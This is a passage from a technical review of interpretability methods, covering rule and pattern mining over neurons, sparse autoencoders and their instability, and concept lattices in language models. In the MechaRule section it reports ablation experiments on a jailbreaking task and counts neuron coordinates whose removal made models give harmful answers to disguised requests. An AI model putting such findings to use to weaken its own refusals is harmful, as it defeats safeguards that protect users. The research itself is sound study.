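*What's in the Box?* (Fischer, Oláh and Vreeken, 2021) applied MDL to neural networks with an algorithm called ExplaiNN. Each row of its table is an image, and each column is a neuron from one of two layers. A ReLU neuron counts as on if its activation is above zero. A rule X → Y links a group of neurons in one layer to a group in the other. The analysis starts at the output, where class labels take the place of neurons, and works backwards. If Y appears on the left of another rule, Y → Z, the rules form a chain that traces a class back through the network.

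ExplaiNN uses conditions of the form "at least *k* of these neurons are on", so a rule can hold even when some neurons in the group are off. This makes a large difference when activations are noisy. In the earlier example of ten neurons that each miss 5% of a feature's 1,000 tokens, all ten are on at only about 600 tokens, but at least eight are on at about 988. Setting *k* to 1 turns the condition into "or", which is useful for class labels because only one of them can be on at a time. Loose conditions add to the length of the encoding, which has to include a correction for every neuron that deviates from the rule.

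The supplement, *Exploring the Inner Life of Neural Networks with Robust Rules*, works through an example without noise corrections. Four neurons over 100 rows take 375.9 bits when encoded separately. Adding one rule, A → BC, reduces this to 284.4 bits, including about 13 bits for the rule.

Two layers of just ten neurons have about a million possible rules, and any subset of those rules is a candidate solution. ExplaiNN therefore searches greedily:

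1. For each neuron y in the second layer, it lists the neurons x in the first layer for which y is on in more than a share θ of x's rows, highest share first.
2. It takes the first neuron on this list, then the first two, and so on, as the group X. For each group it tries every value of *k*, then adds the rule that saves the most bits, if any does.
3. It looks for pairs of rules whose X groups differ by at most μ neurons. It joins their Y groups, and tries both the union and the intersection of their X groups.
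4. It makes the merges that save bits, and repeats the last two steps until no merge helps.

Unlike closed-pattern mining, this search isn't guaranteed to be complete, so ExplaiNN can miss a rule even if it would greatly shorten the description. One example is the rule for the rare feature with five neurons. Any two of those neurons are on together in about 1,300 rows, against about 1,250 expected by chance, a difference well within random variation. The rule is only visible when several neurons are considered together, but ExplaiNN chooses them individually. Lowering θ to zero would put the right neurons on the list, but they would be scattered among thousands of others. Fischer and colleagues point out that the score lacks monotonicity and submodularity, the mathematical properties that would allow an efficient search with guarantees.

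Even the greedy search has a high worst-case running time. With n rows and two layers of I and J neurons, the time grows in proportion to n × J × I³ for creating rules and n × J⁴ × I for merging them. For two layers of 3,072 neurons each and 500,000 rows, the merging bound is about 10²³ steps, and doubling the size of both layers would multiply it by 32. The researchers report that actual runs are much faster and that ExplaiNN handles several thousand neurons.

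They first tested it on artificial tables of 10,000 rows with up to 500 planted rules. It recovered most of the rules exactly and returned no redundant ones. It also worked when 10% of the entries were flipped at random, which left more noise than signal in the table.

They then ran it on image classifiers: a small network for handwritten digits (MNIST), two networks trained on ImageNet (VGG-S and GoogLeNet), and a version of VGG-S fine-tuned to recognise 102 kinds of flower. The digit and flower networks took minutes on ordinary hardware, and the ImageNet networks took up to six hours. The lists ranged from a few hundred to 3,000 rules, far fewer than a closed-pattern miner produces but still a lot to read.

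One rule linked seven flat-faced dog breeds to five neurons in the last hidden layer of VGG-S. An image generated to activate all five neurons resembled the face these breeds share, while images generated for individual neurons were hard to interpret. Other rules separated huskies from malamutes or split Great Danes into three groups by coat. One chain for a set of dog breeds led back to side views of animals, which the researchers interpret as overfitting to the training photographs. After fine-tuning, the neuron groups responded to nearly the same shapes and patterns as before, so fine-tuning seems to have changed mainly how the network used its existing features.

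To test whether the network depends on the rules, Fischer and colleagues zeroed the weights connecting a class to the neurons in its rules. Accuracy on that class fell much further than when they zeroed the same number of random weights, and in most cases it fell to zero. This shows that the neurons matter for the class, but not that their grouping does, because neurons chosen individually for being active on the class might have had a similar effect. Fischer and colleagues left language models to future work.

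### Learning patterns with an autoencoder

*Differentiable Pattern Set Mining* (Fischer and Vreeken, 2021) replaced the search with training. Its system, BinaPs, is an autoencoder in which every hidden unit is a pattern. Each weight between a column and a hidden unit is 0 or 1, and a 1 means that the column belongs to the pattern. A unit turns on when the number of its columns that are on reaches a learned threshold, which is at least two. Each active unit then switches on all of its columns in the output, and the system is trained to make the output match the original row.

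Gradient descent can't adjust weights that jump between 0 and 1, so BinaPs stores a probability for each weight. On every pass it draws the actual weights at random from these probabilities, then uses the error to adjust the probabilities. After training, it rounds them to get the final patterns. BinaPs also penalizes a missing 1 more than a false 1 when the table has few 1s, because an output of all 0s would otherwise score well. If 5% of the table is 1s, the penalty for a missing 1 is 19 times as large.

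Finding the best number of patterns is NP-hard, but Fischer and Vreeken found that BinaPs can start with one hidden unit per column of the data and will empty the units that aren't needed. They compared it with Slim, a greedy miner based on minimum description length (MDL).

| Table | Rows × columns | BinaPs | Slim |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA amplification | 2,458 × 391 | 131 patterns, 26 seconds | 281 patterns, 2 seconds |
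| Traffic accidents | 340,183 × 468 | 78 patterns, 6 minutes | 12,261 patterns, 21 hours |
| Grocery orders | 2,704,831 × 1,235 | 328 patterns, 44 minutes | 8,119 patterns, 8 hours |
| News-site clicks | 990,002 × 41,270 | 302 patterns, 5 hours | did not finish |
| Human genomes | 2,504 × 226,623 | 42 patterns, 9 minutes | did not finish |

BinaPs ran on a powerful graphics processor and Slim on ordinary processors, so their running times aren't directly comparable. Still, a layer of 3,072 neurons over 500,000 tokens is well within the sizes BinaPs handled. A short list isn't necessarily better. BinaPs recovered most of the planted patterns in artificial data, but *DiffVersify*, a later system of the same kind, reports that such methods tend to find too few patterns when the data is noisy or has many columns.

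*Finding Interpretable Class-Specific Patterns through Efficient Neural Search* (Walter, Fischer and Vreeken, 2024) introduced DiffNaps, which adds a simple classifier to the hidden units so that training rewards patterns that both reconstruct the row and help predict its class. One motivation was that subgroup discovery still tends to return redundant patterns when it lists the best *k*. On artificial data with 5,000 columns, DiffNaps recovered the planted patterns almost as well with a fifth of their 1s erased as with none erased.

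Its output can be long. It returned about 1,000 patterns for four subtypes from 187 breast-cancer samples, more than five per sample. On tables with fewer than about a hundred columns, it did no better than existing methods, and Walter and colleagues recommend methods with guarantees for tables of that size.

BinaPs has the same basic structure as an SAE, and both learn by gradient descent. They differ mainly in the weights, since a BinaPs unit is a list of columns and an SAE latent is a weighted direction. Mining and dictionary learning therefore have no sharp border between them, because how a method searches is a separate choice from what kind of item it returns.

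| Method | Item | Search | Guaranteed complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-pattern mining | Set of neurons, all on | Exhaustive | Yes, above the minimum support |
| ExplaiNN | Rule between two sets, at least *k* on | Greedy | No |
| BinaPs | Set of neurons, at least *k* on | Gradient descent | No |
| SAE | Weighted direction | Gradient descent | No |

Exhaustive search makes the list of patterns complete, but the patterns are readable because they are defined by sets of neurons. An analyst who needs to cover a whole layer can therefore give up completeness and still get patterns that fit on one line. Patterns can also keep some information about magnitudes. *Differentiable Interval Bottlenecks for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Numerical Data* (2026) describes a trained model whose patterns are made of numerical ranges instead of on/off states. The model reconstructed numerical tables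 better than BinaPs did, which is unsurprising because BinaPs was built for binary data.

### How SAE dictionaries repeat and divide features

SAEs also produce redundant latents, some of which don't look like duplicates. In *feature splitting*, a wider dictionary replaces one latent with several more specific ones. Shi and colleagues describe a case from GPT-2 Small, in a task where the model must work out which of two named people receives something. A yes-or-no property of the names' position was spread over at least ten latents. Each fired on a small set of prompts with no obvious meaning, and the sets hardly overlapped.

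In *feature absorption*, a general latent stays off in cases that a more specific latent covers. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) gives the example of a latent for words starting with S that doesn't fire on "short". The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose 10% of all tokens start with S, 1% of all tokens are "short", and a latent has value 1 when it is on. If each feature has its own latent, "short" turns both on, and the average penalty is 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11. If the direction of the "short" latent also contains the S direction, the S latent can stay off for that word without hurting reconstruction, which lowers the penalty to 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10.

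Shi and colleagues give the general formula. Let p₁₁ be the share of tokens with both features, p₁₀ the share with only the general one, and δ the degree of absorption from 0 to 1. The expected penalty is

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

which falls as δ rises. They caution that this covers only one simple family of solutions, so it doesn't prove that the best possible SAE absorbs features. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* goes further and argues that splitting and absorption both follow naturally from what makes a sparse dictionary optimal. If so, longer training alone won't remove them.

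*Tree SAE* (2026) describes the standard test for absorption and splitting, which uses the first letters of words. A linear classifier finds the direction for each letter, and a second classifier picks the few latents that best detect it. Absorption is how often those latents fail on words that start with the letter. A letter counts as split if adding another latent raises the F1 score by more than 0.03.

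Absorption rates reach about 0.35 in the studies that Shi and colleagues review, and are higher for wider and sparser dictionaries. In *C²R* (2026), a standard SAE on Gemma-2-2B had an absorption rate of 0.20 and used an average of 1.12 latents per letter, or 29 latents for 26 letters. A penalty that encourages consistency across samples lowered absorption to 0.06. A stronger penalty lowered it to 0.04, but preserved the model's predictions slightly less well. Splitting hardly changed, although 26 letters are too few to measure it very precisely.

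These rates are based on the assumption that the model has a single feature for each first letter. Shi and colleagues note that the test compares latents with the classifier's directions, not the model's own units. If the model handles "short" separately, an SAE that appears to absorb the S feature may be describing the model correctly.

### Different seeds, different dictionaries

Training the same SAE twice with different random starting weights gives different dictionaries. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) paired the latents of two dictionaries one to one to make the pairs as similar as possible. It counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights both gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M, a small open model,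 shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

SAEs with wider dictionaries overlapped less from one training run to another, while longer training increased the overlap. SAEs with the original sparsity penalty were more stable than top-k SAEs. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in one SAE appeared in none of the others. Many of these latents had clear descriptions, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single training run therefore misses features that another run would find.

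There are theoretical reasons to expect this. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) shows that a dictionary with more latents than features can have zero loss in many different ways, some of which recover none of the true features. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), none of 200 SAEs trained on artificial data recovered all the known features, although their reconstructions were nearly perfect.

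Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 top-k SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures partly because the dictionaries were smaller and the researchers compared only decoder directions. Most latents reappeared either nearly always or almost never. The unstable ones fired less often, and more often responded to surface details such as fragments of words. Removing them did little damage to reconstruction or next-token prediction, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable ones to make up for their lower firing rate.

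As a group, the unstable latents covered much the same region of activation space in every run, but the SAEs seem to divide that region differently each time. This makes the instability less worrying for reconstruction, though an analyst who wants to name individual latents still has no reason to prefer one division to another.

*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reduces the problem by returning to classical sparse coding. It removes the encoder and solves a separate optimisation problem for each activation vector. It then corrects the values for shrinkage and penalises similar latents that fire together. The paper tests the method on GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and two image models, training each dictionary with three seeds.

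The average similarity between matched latents was 0.84, 17.6% higher than the average for six types of SAE. The correlation between their activations was 0.78, 35.9% higher than the SAE average. Compared with the best SAE on each measure, the gains were only 1.9% and 13.3%. The new latents detected concepts in text about as well as SAE latents did, but training them took more computation. Choi and colleagues didn't test models with billions of parameters.

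Consistency and redundancy should be measured together, because duplicate latents can make a dictionary appear more consistent. In one of their experiments, the Pythia dictionary had a higher similarity between seeds without the penalty on similar latents (0.84 against 0.81), but 3,191 of its 12,288 latents were duplicates. With the penalty, there were no duplicates.

Exhaustive mining has no random seed, so the same table, threshold and minimum support always give the same list. This is an advantage over SAEs, but new text gives a new table, and a few flipped entries can change which patterns are closed. To check how stable a list is, an analyst can mine two halves of the text separately and test whether each pattern in one list has a high Jaccard overlap with some pattern in the other, measured on a third set of tokens. BinaPs draws its weights at random during training, so it should be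 tested with several seeds, like an SAE.

### Mining latents instead of neurons

The columns of the table can also be SAE latents. In 2024, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom looked for latents that fire on the same tokens in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2b. For GPT-2, they counted a latent as on when its value was above 1.5. They calculated the Jaccard overlap of every pair, linked the pairs whose overlap was above a cut-off, and raised that cut-off until no connected group had more than 200 latents. This is simpler than pattern mining because it only considers pairs.

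Some of the groups formed recognisable sets, such as the months of the year. One group in Gemma fired on the word "of" in phrases about quantities. One of its latents was on for all of these phrases, while others distinguished "one of", "some of" and "all of". The "some of" latent was stronger than the "all of" latent for "many of", but weaker for "almost all of". A table of ones and zeros would record both latents as on for both phrases and lose this difference in strength.

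Groups became smaller and rarer as the dictionaries grew from 768 to 49,152 latents, which suggests that latents in wide SAEs are more independent. This leaves fewer patterns to find, but the latents are also easier to mine. About 30 latents were on per token in the wider GPT-2 dictionaries, which gives 4,060 triples per row, compared with nearly 600,000 for the 154 neurons per row estimated earlier for a GPT-2 Small layer. However, the patterns depend on the SAE, so training it with a different seed may change them.

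Searching for latents that fire together can't repair splitting or absorption, because the latents involved mostly fire on different tokens. For example, the "short" latent is on exactly where the S latent is off. A condition such as "at least one of these latents is on" would cover both, and ExplaiNN can already express it. To find such groups, the search would need a target, such as the first letter of the word or a neuron in a later layer that responds to all of them.

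## Where these methods have been tested, and what they found in language models

No published study appears to have both run closed-pattern mining, subgroup discovery or MDL rule mining on a language model's neurons and trained an SAE on the same layer. The mining results come mostly from image classifiers and graph networks, and the SAE results mostly from language models. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, come closest to combining mining with SAEs. They applied formal concept analysis (FCA) to a language model, using a table whose columns were SAE latents rather than neurons.

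| Method | Study | Network | Data | What the researchers scored | SAE on the same network? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed patterns / FCA | Hirth and Hanika | Image classifiers | Fruits-360, ImageNet | Match with the network's predictions | No |
| Closed patterns / FCA | Zhang and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | 168,964 tokens | Match between latents and the first letters of words | Yes, its latents are the columns |
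| Subgroup discovery | INSIDE-GNN, DISCERN | Graph networks | Molecules, proteins, artificial graphs | Agreement with the network's decisions and effect on them | No |
| Subgroup discovery | NeuroLogic | DistilBERT | Tweets | Accuracy of the rules | No |
| MDL rules | ExplaiNN | Image classifiers | Digits, ImageNet, flowers | Accuracy after cutting a rule's weights | No |
| SAEs | Cunningham and colleagues, Bricken and colleagues | Small language models | General text | Reconstruction, quality of labels, effect on predictions | Yes, but no pattern mining |

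NeuroLogic is the only system in the table that searched a language model's own neurons, and it needed tweets labelled with four emotions. The published scores can't be used to rank the methods because they measure different things. A handful of other studies use part of the mining approach on language models.

### On/off patterns in GPT-2 Small

Balogh ran 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text through GPT-2 Small and counted a neuron as on when its output was above 0.1. The aim was to find out when the last layer's MLP does something that a simple linear map could not. For each token, with MLP input x and output y, Balogh fitted the best linear approximation and measured what was left over:

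δ = y − (Wx + b)

Balogh sorted the tokens by the size of δ and called the lowest 25% linear, those between the 50th and 70th percentiles barely nonlinear, and the top 5% highly nonlinear. Balogh then compared how often each of the 3,072 neurons fired in two of these groups, one neuron at a time, and kept the neurons with the largest differences.

Balogh found eight neurons by comparing linear tokens with barely nonlinear ones. Each token has one of 256 possible on/off patterns across these neurons, and Balogh looked for patterns that were much more common among the barely nonlinear tokens.

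| Neurons on (the rest of the eight are off) | Enrichment | Typical tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2821 | 41.1 times | a, and, is, the, had |
| 2821 and 1829 | 17.8 times | was, and, the, to, his |
| 2821 and 2600 | 13.9 times | he, she, it, had |

Balogh interprets these as function words, function words in past-tense narrative, and subject pronouns with auxiliaries, and compares the layer to a soft part-of-speech tagger. The figure of 41 compares barely nonlinear tokens with linear ones, so it doesn't measure how much more often the pattern holds on function words than on other words. Balogh chose the grammatical labels by reading the typical tokens, and several tokens appear under more than one pattern. Running a part-of-speech tagger over the same text would test the labels directly.

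Balogh's search was also not exhaustive. It counted patterns for one set of eight neurons, chosen by ranking neurons individually, out of about 2 × 10²³ possible sets from 3,072 neurons. This ranking could never select a neuron that fires equally often in both groups, even if it was informative in combination with another. A mining algorithm would also have returned shorter patterns, such as "2821 on" with no condition on the other seven.

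### Seven usual neurons and one exception

Balogh's better-known result comes from comparing linear tokens with highly nonlinear ones. Seven neurons, including neuron 2, are on for 75 to 99% of the linear tokens but only 16 to 26% of the highly nonlinear ones. Neuron 2123 shows the opposite pattern and is on for 0.4% of the linear tokens and 80.7% of the highly nonlinear ones. Balogh calls the seven neurons "default-on" and neuron 2123 an exception handler. He then counts how many of the seven are on at each token.

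| Default-on neurons that are on | Share of tokens | Neuron 2123 on | Size of the MLP's output | Rise in perplexity without the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 94.7% | 194 | 43.3% |
| 3 | 5.2% | 24.4% | 102 | 26.7% |
| 5 | 19.1% | 4.5% | 82 | 17.6% |
| 7 | 25.9% | 0.5% | 70 | 10.1% |

The trend is very regular and continues through the rows omitted here. It is less clear that the neurons form a switch. Balogh reports that neuron 2123 is 93 to 98% mutually exclusive with each of the seven and describes this as "a hard IF/ELSE". This percentage is one minus the Jaccard overlap, so it is high for any pair in which one neuron fires rarely. Two independent neurons with the firing rates of 2123 and 2 would score 89%, compared with the 95.7% that Balogh measured. Neuron 2 is on for about a third of the tokens where 2123 is on, far below its usual 78%. The two clearly tend not to fire together,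 but an if/else would not have so many exceptions.

Balogh ran two controls. The first drew 1,000 random sets of seven frequently active neurons and one rarely active one. In the real set, the firing rate of neuron 2123 varies by 94 percentage points depending on how many of the seven are on, compared with at most 53.5 points in the random sets. On mutual exclusivity alone, however, 220 of the random sets scored higher than the real one. The second control repeated the analysis on an untrained GPT-2 Small, and the trend disappeared.

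Both controls make it unlikely that the trend comes from firing rates or the architecture alone. But Balogh chose the eight neurons from the whole layer because they track nonlinearity, and any neurons that closely track the same quantity will also track each other. The random sets were not chosen this way, and neuron 2123 in the untrained network is an arbitrary neuron. A stricter control would select the eight neurons that best track some other property of the text, such as capitalisation, and check whether the trend is just as steep.

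### How far the GPT-2 claims hold up

The comparison of on/off values with full activations mentioned earlier is limited evidence that thresholding loses little. The task was to predict whether a token was in the most nonlinear 25%. Always answering "no" would be right 75% of the time, so the eight on/off values (79.2%) and the full activations (78.8%) each added only about four points. The result therefore shows only that thresholding preserved the small amount these neurons could contribute. The choice of neurons also favoured the on/off version, because Balogh had ranked them by how often they were on. A small decision tree did slightly better, with 80.7% against a baseline of 74.7%.

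The rise in perplexity in the table comes from removing the entire MLP at those tokens. It confirms that the layer matters more where the default-on neurons are off, as one would roughly expect of neurons chosen for tracking nonlinearity. When Balogh zeroed neuron 2123 alone, perplexity changed by less than 0.1% at every level, and forcing the neuron on where all seven others were on had no measurable effect either. Balogh concludes that 2123 indicates when the layer is doing nonlinear work but does not control that work.

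However, removing one neuron can have little effect even if its group matters. Shilov and colleagues found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, spread over six layers, that promote words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". They measured changes in the model's prediction by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. Removing all six gave a median divergence of 4.99. When they kept the six, plus four neurons that rank among the most influential on more than 20% of prompts, and removed the other 86,006 in those layers, the divergence was 0.053. With those 86,006 already removed, also removing any one of the six made almost no difference. But in another group, which copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Balogh zeroed only neuron 2123, not all eight neurons together, so that set could be redundant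 in the same way as the six vowel neurons.

There is also no good evidence yet on whether the pattern survives or fades in larger models. Balogh found no clean version of it in GPT-2 Medium or GPT-2 Large. In GPT-2 Medium, for example, neuron 2123 was on for about 2% of tokens regardless of how many of the other seven were on. But the test used the neuron numbers from GPT-2 Small, and these have no shared meaning between separately trained models. Balogh acknowledges that each model needs its own search, which no one has yet done. Even within GPT-2 Small, only the last layer has the full set of seven, and layers 4 to 6 have nothing similar.

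Balogh didn't compare the neurons with the public SAEs for GPT-2 Small. Balogh argues that an SAE might label neuron 2123 without revealing its relation to the other seven neurons. That is true if an analyst reads latents one at a time, but an analyst can also tabulate which latents fire together, as Clarke and colleagues did for GPT-2 Small.

Shilov and colleagues found their groups with a method closer to mining than Balogh's ranking. For each prompt, they kept the five neurons per layer with the most influence on the prediction, estimated as the neuron's activation times the gradient of the prediction's log-probability. They then linked pairs that appeared together much more often than their separate frequencies would predict. A pair needed to appear in only five of ten million prompts, so the method could keep rare patterns, and considering only pairs kept the number of candidates manageable.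 Random groups passed the same test on only 3% of new prompts, compared with the 10.3% given earlier. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) also looks for recurring combinations of MLP neurons without labels, but it uses matrix factorisation, which keeps graded values.

### MechaRule: which inputs depend on a neuron

The subgroup searches described earlier take a neuron's activity as the target and look for a readable description of when it is on. Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026), in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, use a different target: whether removing the neuron changes the model's answer. Their system, MechaRule, has four stages:

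1. A language model compares inputs on which the studied model succeeded and failed, and proposes yes-or-no properties such as "the first operand is divisible by 3". A rule learner combines these into rules that predict success.
2. A gradient-based method shortlists the neurons that seem relevant to each rule.
3. MechaRule replaces whole groups of neurons with their average activations. If this changes too few answers, it drops the group. Otherwise it splits the group in half and tests each half, down to single neurons.
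4. For each neuron that remains, the rule learner looks for a rule that predicts which answers change when that neuron alone is replaced.

In MechaRule, a "neuron" is a coordinate of the vector that an MLP adds to the residual stream, rather than the usual hidden unit inside the MLP. As the first section explained, there is less reason to expect these coordinates to be individually meaningful, so the results are only indirect evidence about mining hidden neurons.

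The third stage saves most of the computation. If k of N coordinates matter, finding them by repeatedly splitting groups in half takes on the order of k log₂(N/k) + k tests. For 40 out of 43,008, that is about 440 tests instead of 43,008. Unlike a pattern miner, which can safely discard whole branches of its search, this stage can miss important coordinates, because the effects of two coordinates can cancel out and make their group appear harmless.

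Sovrano and colleagues tested MechaRule on three models and two main tasks, arithmetic and jailbreaking. The arithmetic task used the four basic operations on numbers below 300. In the jailbreaking task, a harmful answer to a disguised request counted as a "success". They considered a rule good if its correlation with the real changes on held-out inputs was at least 0.70, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

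| Task | Model | Success rate | Coordinates found | With a good rule | Successes undone | Failures turned into successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Qwen2-7B | 71.8% | 135 | 114 | 100% | 72.8% |
| Arithmetic | Qwen2-1.5B | 55.2% | 40 | 12 | 100% | 48.6% |
| Arithmetic | GPT-J-6B | 2.0% | 310 | 115 | 100% | 11.7% |
| Jailbreaking | Qwen2-7B | 9.6% | 120 | 49 | 97.6% | 28.7% |
| Jailbreaking | Qwen2-1.5B | 6.6% | 199 | 81 | 100% | 32.5% |
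| Jailbreaking | GPT-J-6B | 2.7% | 945 | 28 | 100% | 17.3% |

The last two columns give the share of inputs for which replacing at least one coordinate on its own changed the outcome. High figures are not surprising with so many coordinates to try. If fifty coordinates each changed a random tenth of the answers, over 99% of the answers would be changed by at least one of them. The 72.8% for arithmetic errors therefore doesn't mean that any single intervention corrects most mistakes. The number of good rules is more informative. It ranges from 114 of 135 coordinates for Qwen2-7B on arithmetic to 28 of 945 for GPT-J on jailbreaking.

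To check the search, the researchers also replaced every candidate coordinate one at a time in ten settings where this was feasible. MechaRule found 791 of the 1,198 coordinates that this exhaustive test identified, or 66%, with 2.14% of the replacements. It found 129 of the 133 that changed at least half of the answers. It also found 79% of the coordinates whose removal turned a success into a failure, including all 121 of the strongest, but only 25 of the 226 whose removal turned a failure into a success.

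In MechaRule, dividing the inputs by automatic clustering works nearly as well as dividing them by the rules from the first stage, but a misleading division hurts the results. The method produced 399 good rules with the first-stage rules, 342 with clustering, and 124 with deliberately wrong rules.

The results also depend on how one removes a neuron. For Qwen2-7B on arithmetic, replacing a neuron's activation with a real activation close to the average, instead of the average for that position, reduced the number of coordinates with rules from 135 to 50. Gradients and actual removal also pointed to different layers. Layers 3 and 4 contained 42 of the 50 coordinates with the largest measured effects, but none of the 50 that the gradient method ranked highest. Shilov and colleagues also select neurons by gradients, so their method may have missed groups that removal would reveal.

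Only 9 of Qwen2-7B's coordinates were important for both arithmetic and jailbreaking, which suggests that removing a coordinate mostly does not damage the model in general. It could have done so because early coordinates can influence everything that comes after them. Sovrano and colleagues did not run an SAE on any of these models.

### Lattices from a language model's answers

The remaining studies also build a lattice, but from tables with different columns. In *From Tokens to Lattices*, Xiong and Staab (2025) built their table from the predictions of BERT, an older kind of language model that fills in blanks. They filled one blank in sentences such as "The ___ is an animal that can ___" and recorded the probability BERT gave each word for the other blank. They then took the average or maximum over three wordings to get a table of objects by attributes. They rescaled the logarithms of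 the probabilities to between 0 and 1, set a threshold of around 0.5, and applied ordinary FCA.

The lattice for countries and their official languages grouped together places where people speak both German and French, including Switzerland, Luxembourg and Belgium, although nobody had defined such a category. The best version of BERT put a correct answer first 75% of the time for this dataset, but only 8% of the time for 25 animal behaviours. FCA worked as intended in both cases, but the quality of the lattice depended on the table. The table records what BERT predicts, not which neurons are on, so it contains no information about how the model represents any of this internally.

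Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, moved the idea inside the model. Each attribute m, such as "can fly", gets a direction d_m in the space of the model's last hidden state and a threshold τ_m. An object with vector v has the attribute if

v · d_m ≥ τ_m

The vectors that satisfy this condition form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. A concept with several attributes is the region where their half-spaces overlap, so "bird" might be the overlap of "can fly", "has feathers" and "lays eggs". Adding "can hunt" shrinks the region, just as adding a neuron to a pattern reduces the number of rows that match it.

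Xiong tested this on five parts of WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. GPT-4o chose the attributes and decided which objects had them. From these labels, Xiong fitted each direction with linear discriminant analysis, which looks for the direction that best separates objects with the attribute from those without it:

d_m = (Σ₊ + Σ₋ + λI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the average vectors of the two groups, Σ₊ and Σ₋ describe how each group spreads around its average, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The threshold is halfway between the groups' average positions along d_m. These are the F1 scores for Llama 3.1 8B, with a simpler method based on average vectors for comparison:

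| Domain | Objects | Attributes | Predicting attributes (simpler method) | Predicting the hierarchy (simpler method) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 7,342 | 100 | 82.5 (63.7) | 77.1 (66.7) |
| Plants | 7,704 | 145 | 82.4 (63.3) | 70.4 (63.8) |
| Food | 2,506 | 184 | 80.1 (68.1) | 75.4 (55.7) |
| Events | 1,009 | 60 | 71.5 (63.9) | 68.3 (59.1) |
| Cognition | 2,802 | 107 | 75.0 (68.4) | 69.6 (56.8) |

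Random directions scored about 45 to 50 on the attributes. Gemma 7B gave similar results, and Mistral 7B gave somewhat worse ones. For Mistral on plants, the fitted directions scored 57.1 on the hierarchy and the simpler method scored 60.5, although Xiong writes that the fitted directions always did better.

The scores are good evidence that one direction and one threshold can capture many everyday attributes, but weaker evidence for a lattice. Xiong proves that the thresholded attributes form a lattice, but the closed patterns of any table of ones and zeros also form one, even if the table is random. The hierarchy test also doesn't use closed patterns. It compares graded attribute profiles to measure how strongly one concept has the attributes that matter for another.

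Some of the examples are also doubtful. The most specific common category of dog and wolf should contain things that are both, but the top results are dog, hound, puppy and terrier. For eagle and falcon, the list includes hawks and ospreys, which are neither. The method seems to find words similar to both members of a pair.

A pattern of GPT-2 neurons is also an overlap of half-spaces, because each neuron is on when a weighted sum of its inputs passes a cut-off. The main problem for mining is that its columns are the model's own neurons, so it has to use whatever directions they have. Xiong instead fits every direction to labelled examples, using all the coordinates of the hidden state. The results therefore support describing concepts as sets of on/off conditions, but they give no reason to think that single neurons make good conditions.

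### Closed patterns over SAE latents

SAE latents are a middle case, because the SAE learns their directions without labels. Zhang and colleagues prove that a combination of on/off conditions can single out a concept exactly if and only if no other input lies within the concept's convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains all its examples. The theorem applies when the directions can be chosen freely, so an exact match may be impossible with a fixed set of latents or neurons, even when this condition holds.

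They then tested combinations on 15 concepts, ten classes of photograph and the five possible star ratings of Yelp reviews, using SAEs trained on the outputs of an image model and a text-embedding model. For one-star reviews, the best single latent from a ReLU SAE reached an F1 score of 0.541, and requiring three latents to be on together raised it to 0.590. With ReLU SAEs, combinations beat single latents on 13 of the 15 concepts. But when top-k SAEs were included, a single top-k latent gave the best score for 12 of the 15. Combining latents seems to help most when each one alone identifies the concept poorly, which suggests that combining polysemantic neurons could also help.

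Zhang and colleagues ran 36 existing SAEs for Gemma-2-2B on words grouped by first letter. They matched each letter with the most selective latent that was on for at least 70% of its words. Only 5% of these latents corresponded closely to the letter. For example, the latent for B was also on for "getBean" and "listBox", so it seems to detect a B somewhere near the start.

Every word that starts with "st" also starts with "s", so the letter groups are nested, and the researchers checked whether the latents were too. Of 58,104 nested pairs, only 0.8% had a separate latent for the narrower group that was on in a strict subset of the rows where the broader group's latent was on. In 39% of pairs, the same latent was the best match for both groups. Xiong's directions followed a human hierarchy much better, but Xiong had fitted them to human labels.

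In the most useful result for pattern mining, Zhang and colleagues looked at the tokens where two latents were both on. For 31% of these token sets, a readable rule described the tokens well, with an F1 score above 0.7. For example, a latent for forms of "add" and another for verbs about sorting were both on for "add", "insert" and "delete", a category that neither latent represented alone. Other pairs had no apparent meaning, even though they fired together 18 times as often as expected. When one latent was on and the other off, a rule worked for only 1 to 4% of sets. For sparse latents, off conditions would therefore mostly make the list of patterns longer, though they may be more useful for neurons that are usually on.

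## Which features each method can find and which it misses

Exhaustive mining guarantees only the first of the two kinds of completeness introduced earlier. It finds every pattern that meets the stated conditions, but some features may not correspond to any pattern. SAE training guarantees neither kind, but its reconstruction error measures how much of the layer's activity the latents leave out. To get a comparable number, mining needs a separate test, such as the decision tree trained on INSIDE-GNN's rules.

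### Three features in two coordinates

Superposition provides a simple example of a feature that a complete list can miss. Suppose a layer stores three features in two coordinates, as directions 120 degrees apart:

f₁ = (1, 0)

f₂ = (−½, √3/2)

f₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

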